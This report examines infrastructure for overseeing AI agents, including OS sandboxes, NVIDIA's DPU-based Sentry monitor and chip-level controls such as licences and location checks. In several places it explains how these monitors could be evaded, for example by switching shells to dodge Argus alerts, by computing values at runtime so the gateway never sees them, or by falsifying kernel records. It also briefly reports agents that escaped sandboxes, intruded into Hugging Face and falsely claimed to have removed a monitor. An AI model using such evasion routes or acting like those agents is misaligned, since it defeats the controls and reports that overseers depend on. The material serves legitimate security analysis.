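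The rules for individual programs have a similar weakness. Red Hat values them because an operator can let Node, which runs JavaScript, connect to GitHub but block curl, a common download tool that an agent might run because of a hidden instruction. But an agent that can write JavaScript can probably make the same request through Node, so these rules should stop crude attacks more reliably than they stop capable agents.

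OpenShell's check on destinations blocks violations from the start. But when an operator first adds rules for individual web requests, OpenShell only logs violations and still forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to avoid breaking the agent's work, then switching to enforcement after checking the rules. If the operator forgets to switch, OpenShell will keep logging forbidden writes without blocking them.

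NVIDIA concedes in its account of the agent stack that infrastructure enforcement is "not infallible". The policy being enforced can be wrong, and a permitted service can have effects beyond the runtime's control. This claim is narrower than the one in the announcement and much easier to defend.

### Microsoft's sandbox for Windows

Microsoft has adopted the same principle in Windows with Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which became generally available in October 2026. The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), argues that an agent "cannot be its own security authority". It gives the example of an agent updating a website. The agent needs to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site works, but it might decide that changing it is the quickest way to finish. With MXC, the developer can let the agent read the configuration but not change it, and Windows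 should then block any change whatever the model decides.

MXC does less than OpenShell by itself. It takes one policy and translates it into whatever form of isolation the operating system offers. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes three forms:

- Process isolation confines a single program and the code it generates. It is fast enough for coding agents, and GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, uses it.
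- Session isolation gives the agent its own Windows account, away from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard. Windows records the agent's actions under that account, so an investigator can tell whether the person or the agent deleted a file.
- A micro-VM is a small virtual machine that separates the agent from Windows with help from the processor. Microsoft had this one on its roadmap in June, and explained that language models are developing the ability to escape from sandboxes.

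The two products are also more partners than rivals, since the Windows version of OpenShell runs on MXC. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company's product therefore depends on MXC, said at Microsoft's October event that the next generation of agents was a "nonstarter" without it.

Microsoft was more cautious during the preview, warning on the project's page in June that developers should not treat any MXC profile as a security boundary and that some generated policies were "overly permissive". A developer's notes, *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, record that the team deleted the warning on 6 October, the day before the first stable release. According to the notes, Microsoft had closed some gaps since the preview, but none of the isolation methods changed when the team deleted the warning. The micro-VMs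 were still experimental, and on a Mac, MXC still could not restrict an agent to named websites. The notes therefore recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents and not against a determined attacker.

### Do the sandboxes hold?

There is little independent evidence on this. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account of MXC, based on the source code published in June. Holmwood says the study documents how Microsoft built the isolation, "not whether it holds".

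In the standard method, Windows creates the agent's process in a suspended state, attaches the restrictions and only then lets it run. This part of the design is reassuring because it follows the same principle as OpenShell, that no agent code should run before the controls are in place.

Holmwood also found a stopgap in session isolation. When a user shares a folder with the agent's account, Windows shares everything inside it too, so sharing the top of the C: drive would expose nearly the whole disk. Microsoft's engineers had added a filter that discards such requests, but it only compares the text of the folder's name. In code comments, they listed alternative spellings and links that could get past it, and noted that the proper fix belonged in Windows. A simple instruction can therefore grant much more than the operator meant. This was preview code, and Microsoft may have fixed the problem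 since.

The other evidence is weaker. According to the developer's notes, someone on the forum Hacker News claimed to have escaped from MXC but gave no proof. Most of the public detail about OpenShell comes from NVIDIA and its partners. Until outsiders publish serious attempts to break out of both products, buyers have to take their strength largely on trust.

Sandboxes have given some reason for doubt. OpenAI's agents got out of theirs in July, and both Landlock and seccomp depend on the Linux kernel, which is too large to pass Anderson's size test. Defenders reply that seccomp reduces the part of the kernel that an agent can attack, and that an operator can add another barrier. Red Hat recommends running each agent in a lightweight virtual machine, so that an agent that breaks out of the sandbox ends up in a disposable system instead of the main one. NVIDIA combines OpenShell with Sentry,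 a monitor that uses separate hardware.

### Recall and the cost of a complete record

A sandbox records what one agent does, but a monitor might also need the e-mail, chat or document that prompted an action to judge whether the user wanted it. Only software at the operating-system level could collect these from every application at once. Microsoft built something similar for a different purpose, and the objections to it suggest that overseeing agents this way would also meet resistance.

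Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a searchable memory for new Windows computers. It took a picture of the screen every few seconds, extracted the text and stored both on the machine. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont examined an early version and found the text in an ordinary database, which malicious software running under the user's account could read. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that copied the database's contents. Microsoft postponed the launch, encrypted the database, required users to confirm their identity before opening it, and made the feature optional. Recall became generally available in April 2025.

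These changes addressed theft from the database, but not the privacy of people who communicate with Recall users. If someone sends a private message set to disappear after an hour, Recall may keep a picture of it on the recipient's computer for months. The sender has no say in this and will probably never know.

Signal, the encrypted messaging service, responded in May 2025 by making its Windows application block screenshots by default to keep messages private from the operating system. It used a setting meant for protecting copyrighted films, because Microsoft had not given messaging applications a proper way to opt out of Recall. Signal acknowledged that the block could interfere with screen readers and other tools for disabled users.

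Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, has extended the criticism to agents. At the SXSW conference in March 2025, she described an agent that finds a concert, buys tickets, puts the date in a calendar and tells the user's friends. It would need access to the browser, a payment card, the calendar and the messaging application, with something close to full control of the system. Whittaker argued that this would break the "blood-brain barrier" between applications and the operating system. Signal can encrypt a message in transit, but encryption does not protect the message from an agent that reads it on the screen.

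Whittaker mainly criticizes the agent, and a sandbox partly answers her. OpenShell and MXC are meant to withhold the access she objects to unless someone grants it, and MXC's separate account keeps the agent away from the user's own desktop. Without a sandbox, an agent running under the user's account could reach far more. But the concert agent is useful only if the user grants it most of that access. The sandbox makes this choice explicit, but granting the access is still risky.

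Her argument applies equally to a monitor that has to see everything the agent might see. The monitor would also hold the private messages, including those from people who never used an agent. This is a strong reason to record the agent's actions at the edge of its sandbox rather than the whole machine, even though an investigator would learn less from the narrower record about what the user wanted.

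### What a faulty monitor did in July 2024

Security companies have long run monitors in the Windows kernel, and their reasons would also apply to monitoring agents. A kernel monitor starts early, can record activity across the machine and is hard for an intruder to switch off. But a fault in the kernel can stop the whole machine, which a fault in an ordinary program rarely does.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a new set of detection rules for Falcon, its monitoring software. One rule needed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Falcon's kernel driver tried to read the missing input from memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

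CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than one per cent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days. Repairs were slow because staff often had to go to each machine, start it in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

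Microsoft has since begun requiring its security partners to test updates and release them in stages, so that a bad update reaches only a few machines at first. It has also added a recovery function to Windows that can download a repair when a machine fails to start. In 2025, it began giving partners a preview of a system that lets their products run outside the kernel, where a crash should do much less damage.

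OpenShell already has some of this separation. Landlock and seccomp enforce fairly simple limits inside the kernel, while the supervisor, an ordinary program, makes the more complicated decisions. If a supervisor crashes, its agents freeze but the computer keeps running. This is probably the right division, and it follows Anderson's advice to keep the trusted part small.

The risk from a bad update remains, however. CrowdStrike's fault was in a rules file, not in a new version of the program, and OpenShell's gateway can also send new network rules to sandboxes while they are running. A faulty rule could cut off every agent in a company at once. Freezing is the safe response for an agent that edits documents, but it may be dangerous for one that controls a physical process. In its account of the agent stack, NVIDIA recommends that such systems move to a safer state approved in advance, which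 may mean continuing under control instead of stopping abruptly.

### Who controls the operating system

Microsoft, Apple and Google make the operating systems on nearly all of the world's personal computers and phones. If oversight of agents moved into those systems, the companies would decide what counts as an agent, which limits are available and what the logs contain. All three also offer AI products, so they would be setting rules for their competitors.

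Windows already does some of this. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), summarising a Dark Reading report, describes controls announced in November that let a company's administrators find 60 types of agent on employees' machines, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Administrators can also restrict agents they haven't approved.

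There is a good case for such controls, because a company can't supervise an agent it doesn't know about. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations already use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. Administrators decide what to block, but Microsoft decides which agents the system can recognise, so an agent missing from the list may go undetected.

The move out of the kernel raises a similar concern. After the CrowdStrike failure, Microsoft told the *Wall Street Journal* that it could not close the kernel to outside security companies because of a 2009 undertaking to the European Commission, which gives competitors the same access to Windows as Microsoft's own security products. If Microsoft eventually kept the kernel for itself, Windows might crash less often, but outsiders would find it harder to build a monitor as capable as Microsoft's or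 to check what Microsoft's monitor was doing.

An open operating system such as Linux avoids dependence on a single company, but the machine's owner can remove its controls on agents. Landlock and seccomp restrict a program only if someone applies them, and the owner chooses whether to install OpenShell. Someone who wants to run an open-weight model without limits can leave OpenShell out, or change its source code and keep the name. On a machine that its owner fully controls, the runtime can therefore protect the owner from the agent, but it can't stop the owner from using the agent to harm other people. A closed device, such as a phone that runs only software approved by its maker, is much harder to modify, but deciding what software can run also gives the maker a lot of power.

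## The case for a separate security processor

A runtime such as OpenShell runs on the same machine as the agent, so an agent that takes over the kernel could switch the runtime off. A monitor on a separate security processor should keep working, because an agent that controls the main machine can't change the monitor's rules as long as the processor stays isolated from that machine.

Cloud companies already use this arrangement to keep their customers apart. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Amazon's Nitro system moves security-sensitive work onto network cards, which isolate one virtual machine from another. A network card is a convenient place for a monitor because it handles the traffic that leaves the machine. Engineers call a network card that can run its own security software a data processing unit (DPU).

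On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA applied the idea to agents with its Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with Sentry, a monitor that runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4 DPU. Sentry is optional, so a company that uses OpenShell may not have it (Mascellino, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*). In the launch post, NVIDIA (2026) compares agents to web pages. The web became safer when browsers stopped trusting the code in pages, and NVIDIA argues that agents likewise need controls that don't depend on their good behaviour.

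### On the path to the model

An agent needs its model for every new decision. A device that controls the connection between them can therefore read what the agent is deciding and stop it from making more decisions. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a design in which the agents run on machines with Vera processors, and each machine can reach the model only through BlueField-4.

Encryption would normally hide the traffic on that path. Sentry's gateway, DOCA Tower, makes it readable through TLS termination. In the usual form of this technique, the operator sets up the agent's machine to trust the gateway's certificate. The agent's encrypted connection to the model then ends at the gateway, which decrypts and checks each request. If a request passes, the gateway sends it to the model over a second encrypted connection, and the reply returns the same way.

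The gateway checks each request against rules written for Open Policy Agent, an open-source rule evaluator. A rule can depend on which software sent the request. For example, the operator might allow requests only from a container (a program packaged with everything it needs) whose digital fingerprint matches an approved version. Sentry can also use AI models to detect changes in an agent's behaviour. These models can run in the path of the traffic or alongside it. Running them alongside causes less delay, but a harmful message may get through before they classify it.

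Without decryption, the security processor in the purchasing example had only encrypted packets to inspect. With Sentry, the 5,000-euro order passes through the gateway in the model's reply, as a tool request with a price. If the operator has added the 500-euro limit to the rules, the gateway could block the request before it reaches the harness, even if the agent has disabled the harness's own check. The agent could still evade the rule with a script that calculates the quantity only when it runs, because the price would then not appear in the model's reply.

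### Inspecting the machine's memory

Model traffic shows what the agent asked for, but not everything its machine did afterwards. For that, Sentry has a second component, DOCA Argus, which reads the machine's memory from the card. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes how it works:

1. Argus identifies which version of the Linux kernel the machine is running and applies a matching map of its memory. The map shows where the kernel keeps its records of programs, files and connections.
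2. It reads those areas by direct memory access, which lets a device read main memory without going through the main processor.
3. It translates the raw data into descriptions, such as "this program opened this file".
4. It compares the descriptions with the operator's rules and reports any match as an event or, if the match suggests a threat, an alert.

Argus can report the fingerprints of the programs and libraries that run, the commands that started them, and the files and network connections they use. Two of its most serious alerts warn that someone has cleared or turned off the command history in Bash, a common Linux shell. An agent might do this to hide its actions, but Argus supports no other shell, so the agent could avoid both alerts by using a different one.

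Another NVIDIA manual gives an example of checking a single program from outside. The card examines the program's memory at intervals for unauthorised changes and reports whether each check passed, until one fails. This suits a harness or a monitor, whose code should stay the same while it runs. It is much less useful against instructions hidden on a web page, because these may change only the text in the agent's prompt and leave the approved program intact. The gateway would have to catch those instructions.

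Argus also pauses between scans for a time the operator sets, so it could miss a program that starts and finishes during a pause. A more basic problem is that an intruder who controls the kernel can falsify its records, for instance by removing a program from the list of running programs. NVIDIA therefore goes too far in calling the machine's memory "the authoritative source of truth for system activity", because the intruder can alter that memory even if the card that reads it is hard to tamper with.

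Argus only observes. A related product called DOCA Vault uses its findings to control access to files. Vault makes networked storage look like a local drive, so that each request to open, read or write a file passes through the card. Vault can then refuse a request from a program that should not have access to the file. NVIDIA expects this to work even if an intruder has taken over the operating system. However, Vault relies on Argus to identify the program, and Argus relies on the kernel's records.

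### What the extra context costs

Combining gateway and memory inspection narrows the semantic gap considerably. AgentSight, described earlier, also matches an agent's model traffic with events on its machine, but it does this inside the kernel, whereas Sentry uses a separate chip. Zheng and colleagues chose the kernel partly because it guarantees that their probes will finish and use memory safely. An intruder who controls the kernel can remove both the probes and the guarantees.

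Suppose a request for an approved model arrives with a valid credential. The gateway alone would let it through. Argus may show that the request came from a script that started a minute ago, not from the approved harness, and a rule that uses this information can reject the request.

A model provider still has a fuller view in some respects, since it may have reasoning that it does not send to the customer and that therefore never passes through the card. Sentry may be most valuable to companies that run open-weight models on their own servers, because it could replace some of the provider monitoring they give up.

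The drawback is that one card reads all the traffic between agent and model, including any passwords that users paste into a prompt. Whoever runs the card can also read the confidential text that a company already sends to its model provider. An intruder who took over the card would gain the same access, much as someone who hijacks the wiretap function in a telephone network can listen to calls.

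NVIDIA promises that Argus protects privacy by extracting only operational and security information and exposing no personal data. That guarantee is hard to accept because Argus can report the commands that people and programs run, which often contain names or even passwords. The promise also doesn't cover the gateway, which has to read the messages to work.

The memory inspection also has a security drawback. Argus needs privileged access to all of the machine's memory, and the operator has to run the machine in a mode that relaxes its normal protection against devices reading memory they shouldn't. A company that adds Argus to guard against a compromised operating system therefore has to trust the card almost completely.

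### How fast is "milliseconds"?

NVIDIA promises that Sentry can isolate or stop an agent within milliseconds. It says the wider set of security software on BlueField-4 can enforce network and file rules at up to 800 gigabits per second. It also promises threat detection up to 1,000 times faster than software-only methods that install nothing on the monitored machine. No outside organisation appears to have published a test of these figures, or of how often Sentry detects misbehaving agents or raises false alarms.

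The closest thing to a test covers only one component, on older hardware. NVIDIA built Sentry's gateway on Envoy, an open-source program that relays and filters traffic. Tetrate, a company that sells Envoy-based products, ran Envoy on a BlueField-3 and reported that moving encryption to dedicated hardware doubled its throughput. This makes decryption on the card look practical, but it doesn't show whether the card can recognise a misbehaving agent.

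In its October account of the whole architecture, NVIDIA (2026) describes quarantine within milliseconds of detecting a violation. That speed is plausible, since network cards routinely block connections that fast, but it doesn't include detection, which may take much longer. Argus can't detect a violation until its next scan, and a classifier may need many messages before an agent's behaviour looks unusual.

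A stop within milliseconds also leaves no time for a person to check the alert. OpenAI's procedure allows half an hour for that. Automatic containment is therefore best kept for violations that are easy to define, such as an unapproved program contacting the model. If a classifier only flags behavior as suspicious, it would probably be better to limit the agent's permissions and call someone. Even with that precaution, one badly written rule could cause an outage like CrowdStrike's.

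After an incident, investigators can check the card's records. NVIDIA describes them as tamper-evident, meaning later changes should be detectable. Such a log would not depend on an agent's honesty, so it would have been useful in the October case at OpenAI, where an agent gave a false account of having removed a monitor.

### Where the design works

Sentry's control over an agent depends on the agent having only one path to the model. If a small open-weight model runs on the same machine as the agent, their messages never cross the network, so the gateway cannot read them. Argus might still detect the model, since it can report which programs are using which AI chips, but it would not provide the text of the conversation.

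WWT, a technology company that advises on such systems, notes that BlueField-4 also doesn't carry traffic on InfiniBand, a fast network for linking machines that train AI models. That traffic goes through other network cards, and Argus can provide only some information about it from the machine's memory. An operator who wants complete mediation has to make sure agents can't use these other routes.

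The design also needs data-centre hardware. NVIDIA puts BlueField-4 into every compute and storage system of Vera Rubin, its platform for large AI data centres. Ordinary companies will have to wait a little longer. *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers* (Martin, 2026) reports that manufacturers including Dell, HPE and Lenovo should have servers with both Vera and BlueField-4 available in the first half of 2027. One NVIDIA partner told Martin that companies used to Intel and AMD processors may be slow to adopt these servers. Argus can also run on the older BlueField-3, but it supports only Linux machines.

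None of this helps with an agent on a laptop or phone. The small company in the purchasing example would have to move its harness from the office computer to a suitably equipped data centre before Sentry could monitor it. Even then, Sentry, like a model provider, could not stop a program that the agent had started on somebody else's server.

### Flaws in older management processors

Computers have had privileged processors beneath the operating system for many years. Their security record is a good reason for caution.

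Most servers contain a management controller, which lets administrators remotely restart the machine, reinstall its software or view its screen, even if the main system has failed. In 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described malware that hid in the controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. The malware blocked updates to the controller while making them appear to succeed, and attackers used it to erase the servers' disks. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw that let them bypass the login in controller software used by several manufacturers.

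Intel's Management Engine is a comparable processor built into most computers with Intel chips. In 2017, Intel disclosed that a years-old flaw in the engine's remote-management feature could give an attacker control of a business computer without the password. Later that year, researchers at the security company Positive Technologies showed that they could run their own code on the engine. Microsoft also found a hacking group that used the remote-management feature, without exploiting a flaw, to move data past the firewall on the main machine.

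In each case, the attackers or researchers benefited from the same independence from the operating system that makes a separate monitor attractive. Security software on the main machine had little chance of noticing an intruder on the separate processor, and reinstalling the operating system would not have removed malware from it.

NVIDIA's own software has had serious flaws too. In 2025 the security company Wiz found a way for a program to escape from its container through NVIDIA's container software (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia built the AI factory*). Because that software sits under nearly every AI workload, Kerravala considers such a flaw a risk to the whole industry. If most data centres adopted Sentry, a flaw in it could be just as widespread.

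The comparison with older processors has limits. Many management controllers ran outdated software and were reachable from networks that shouldn't have had access to them. A careful operator can avoid both mistakes with BlueField-4, and the agent doesn't run on the card. But Sentry has to process messages that the agent has partly written, and it must also read memory that a successful intruder may control. Either could give an attacker a way in.

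The software on the card is also large. The BlueField-3 in Tetrate's test ran Ubuntu, a full version of Linux, before anyone had added classifiers or memory inspection. Moving the monitor to another chip makes it much harder for an agent to reach, but leaves it too large to pass Anderson's size test.

### Attestation, open code and the owner's control

Supporters of separate processors have three replies to these worries. The first is remote attestation, which gives a distant party cryptographic proof of what hardware and software a machine is running. NVIDIA describes the environment on BlueField as attestable. Attestation could have exposed the altered software in the Hewlett Packard Enterprise controllers if a trusted part of the chip had measured it. It would not have helped with Intel's flaws, because the vulnerable software was Intel's own and attestation would have confirmed it as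 genuine.

Open code helps with that second kind of problem, since outsiders can look for flaws before an attacker finds them. Envoy and Open Policy Agent are already open source. Some operators of large data centres have moved their management controllers to OpenBMC, an open-source system that they can inspect and repair themselves. The benefit for Sentry would depend on how much of the remaining software NVIDIA published, including the firmware that starts the card. Attestation would also have to show that the card was running the published version.

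Probably the most important reply is that the machine's owner controls Sentry. The buyer decides whether to use it, which rules it applies and where its alerts go. By contrast, ordinary owners had no official way to turn off Intel's engine. In 2017, Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that disabled most of it. Intel had added the setting to support a US government programme. NVIDIA publicly rejected kill switches in its AI chips in 2025, but it can argue that Sentry is different because the customer controls the switch.

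That argument is weaker in a rented data centre. NVIDIA says that BlueField-4 brings the external network and the network between AI chips under "a single trusted control point", and that tenants cannot access its management functions. This protects tenants from each other, but a tenant whose agents the card monitors has to trust the data centre's operator. At a minimum, such a tenant should ask for attestation of the card's software, a copy of the records about its own agents, and a contract that limits what else the operator may read.

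Owners also depend on whoever makes the card. Vellante (2026), in *Nvidia's scale-in play*, expects BlueField's security role to give NVIDIA more say in how AI data centres operate. Some buyers can avoid this, since *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that Amazon is replacing the network cards in some NVIDIA systems with its own. Few other buyers are large enough to design a card, so most would need a competing manufacturer to offer one.

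## The case for controls built into AI chips

Someone who wants to run an agent without limits can leave out Sentry and remove the controls in the harness and the operating system, but they still need processors to run the model. Supporters of controls built into AI chips want to use this dependence, because a limit in the chip would apply no matter what software the owner installed.

### A narrow supply

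Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* why computing power is easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. A large training run needs a building full of equipment and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and regulators can count calculations. A manufacturer can also give each chip a unique identity, which would let a registry track it from the factory to the scrapyard. By contrast, once a developer releases a model's parameters, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies.

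The chips are also easy to single out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips for data centres. Ansari lists only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as makers of the most advanced processors that year. A rule for a few companies could therefore cover most new AI data centres without affecting phones or cars.

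This advantage may not last. China is spending heavily on its own chip industry, and the assessments Ansari collects of its chips range from "generations behind" to nearly equal to recent Western designs. Developers also need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. Chip controls would work most reliably on the largest models, but a small open-weight model can run on an ordinary computer that the controls would not cover.

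### Locating a chip by signal delay

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and smugglers get round the restrictions by shipping through other countries. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an advocacy group, puts the number smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000. A chip that could prove where it was would make this trade harder to hide. Satellite positioning is a poor way to do it because the owner can feed the receiver false signals. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light:

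1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a private key stored inside it and sends the answer back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which proves which chip replied.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance. Other servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of their circles.

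Suppose a company buys chips for a data centre in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal had to travel both ways. The chip's greatest possible distance from Singapore is therefore:

300 km per millisecond × 4 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 600 km

This chip can't be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip is probably much less than 600 kilometres from Singapore, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and the chip needs time to sign its answer.

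A slow reply gives much less information about where the chips are. If the reply takes 16 milliseconds, the limit grows to 2,400 kilometres and the circle reaches southern China, although the delay may only be due to a congested network. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the worst in such cases. An honest owner with a bad connection would then need another way to prove where the chips were, such as an inspection.

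CAIS Action Fund promises an accuracy of about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. The speed of light alone could guarantee that only if a reply came back within about half a millisecond, which would require a server very close to the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need only several dozen servers and cost less than a million dollars over several years. With so few servers, the 50-mile figure would usually have to rest on assumptions about how fast ordinary internet traffic travels. An owner could exploit those assumptions by renting a private fibre line that avoids the usual detours and congestion. A private line could not defeat the 600-kilometre limit, because no signal travels faster than light, and that limit is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China.

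The check depends on how well the chip protects its private key. An owner who extracted the key could load it into another device in Malaysia, which would answer the challenges while the chip worked in China.

### Licences that run out

An operating licence can stop a chip from being used, because the chip needs regular permission to keep running. A location check only shows an authority where the chip is.

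O'Gara and colleagues describe three parts: a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a short digital message that permits a certain amount of work. The authority signs it, and the chip checks the signature against a key the manufacturer stored in unchangeable memory. The meter counts the work. When the chip has used up the permitted amount, the throttle slows it or shuts it down until a new licence arrives. Each licence carries its chip's number, so the owner can't use it on another chip. It also has a serial number, and the chip rejects any licence with a lower serial number than the last one it accepted.

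The meter could count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. At 1.5 billion ticks per second, a chip gets through about 130 trillion a day, so a licence for 3,900 trillion ticks would cover 30 days of continuous work. If the authority discovers after ten days that the owner has broken the rules and decides not to renew, the chip will still have 2,600 trillion ticks left, enough to run for another 20 days. The owner could spread those ticks over 40 days by switching the chip off half the time, because the licence has no expiry date.

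In one throttling scheme that Ansari describes, the chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so an hour-long calculation would take more than four days.

This design is attractive because it doesn't require a stop signal to reach the chip. A smuggler who disconnects the chip from the internet only makes its licence harder to renew. Intel already sells a similar product for commercial reasons, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences for certain chip functions.

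The drawback is that a licence may take too long to expire. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over a few days in July, and a 30-day licence could easily have outlasted the intrusion. The authority could issue licences for an hour's work instead, but then a fault in its own computers could halt every licensed chip in the world within about an hour, like the CrowdStrike failure on a much larger scale. A sensible authority would probably choose longer licences and accept that they are useless in an emergency.

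### Off-switches spread across the chip

A single licence check gives an attacker a single target. If the owner finds a way to disable it, the rest of the chip works normally. James Petrie, a researcher on hardware controls, has proposed putting thousands of small security blocks all over the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip can't do without. Ansari's account of the design suggests the following sequence:

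1. A block generates a random number, which prevents the owner from using an old licence again.
2. The authority signs a licence for that number.
3. The block verifies the signature and adds to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. If it reaches zero, the block halts its piece of circuitry, and the resulting errors make the chip useless.

An owner who disabled one block would still have to disable all the others. The blocks seem to take up little of the chip. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on NVIDIA's H100 chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is tight, though, once designers add protection against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage. The blocks are also physically exposed across the whole surface of the chip. If they all share one design, a logical flaw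 in it would be present in every block.

Another design puts the controls in a separate processor and seals it and the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone forces the enclosure open, the processor erases its secrets and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. This design is easier to protect, but it again gives attackers a single target.

### How close these controls are

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. None of the chip controls described here has the top rating, "currently deployable". A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and nobody has a clear plan for building a "speculative" one.

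| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay, in software | Near-term |
| Location check built into the hardware, with strong protection against tampering | Requires R&D |
| Licence check using security features of today's chips | Near-term |
| Licence enforced by the hardware against a determined owner | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches spread across the chip | Requires R&D |
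| Disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |

The milder controls are more mature. CAIS Action Fund reports that prototypes of the location check already run on H100 chips, and NVIDIA could deliver it to existing customers as a software update. Hardware changes take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips in use have the new feature. If manufacturers started now, that point would come between about 2032 and 2034, and they would keep selling chips without the feature until then.

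These controls must also resist the chip's owner, who has physical access to it and unlimited time. Most security features in today's AI chips protect cloud customers from each other and aren't designed to stop an attack by the owner. Ansari argues that perfect protection is unnecessary because a company will comply if cheating costs more than obeying the rules. A government with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but it could hardly do this to thousands of chips, and inspectors might find the traces. Ansari is more worried about a state tampering with the design or the factory, which could compromise an entire production run.

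### Why a chip governs a workload and not an agent

All of these mechanisms act on the whole chip, whatever it is computing. In the purchasing example, the chip would do almost the same arithmetic for a 500-euro order as for a 5,000-euro one, and for a purchase with a stolen card as for an honest one.

Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise kinds of computing work from signs such as power use, network traffic and memory activity. According to Ansari, these classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. They could help expose a training run that a developer had failed to declare. But nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the work, for instance by mixing in pointless calculations or dividing the job between data centres. The method also can't be used to distinguish one agent's request from another's.

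Stopping a chip is just as crude. A large model is spread over several chips that depend on each other, so halting one to stop a fraud would interrupt every customer whose requests were running on that group. The fraud might continue anyway, because the provider's software would probably send the interrupted request to another machine. To be certain of stopping the fraud, the authority would have to halt every chip that served the model, whereas the provider could suspend one account.

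Chip controls make more sense when the whole workload is the problem, as with a stolen cluster or a secret training run that breaks a treaty. They are a poor way to deal with a single misbehaving agent. The best case for them may be a data centre whose operator runs thousands of harmful agents and ignores every order to stop, because that operator also controls the provider, the harness and the operating system. The authority would still need evidence from elsewhere that the data centre should be stopped.

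### Beijing's suspicions and NVIDIA's reply

The prospect of remote control over AI chips caused trouble for NVIDIA in China before any law required such control. In July 2025, the US government said it would let NVIDIA resume sales to China of the H20, a chip the company had made less powerful to comply with export rules. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence, and NVIDIA denied the allegation.

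NVIDIA then addressed both governments in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where it says that its chips have none of the three and never should. The company argues that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control and a "gift to hackers", and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption device with built-in access for officials, as a warning.

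The warning about hackers applies to licences too. A thief who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences and keep forbidden chips running. Someone who wanted to stop other people's chips would only have to take the licensing service offline and wait for the licences to expire. NVIDIA's list of at-risk equipment, which includes CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles, is less convincing, because a rule for high-end data-centre chips could exclude most of those devices. But hospitals and airports also use services that run in data centres, so an off-switch there would affect them too.

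The political objection is probably harder to overcome than the technical one. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist letting the United States, or a few chip-producing states, turn off part of their infrastructure. Some designs would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked one out in detail. The H20 affair suggests that even the possibility of such a control may lead a foreign government to distrust the chips.

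### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the bill that NVIDIA and its critics have argued about most, would use only the mildest of these mechanisms. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. As far as is practicable with available techniques, the mechanism must make it possible to check reliably whether someone has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination.

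The definition of a mechanism is broad, covering software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Commerce would choose among them, so a location check by signal delay is one way to comply but not itself a requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that if the "periodic" audits are predictable, the owner can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

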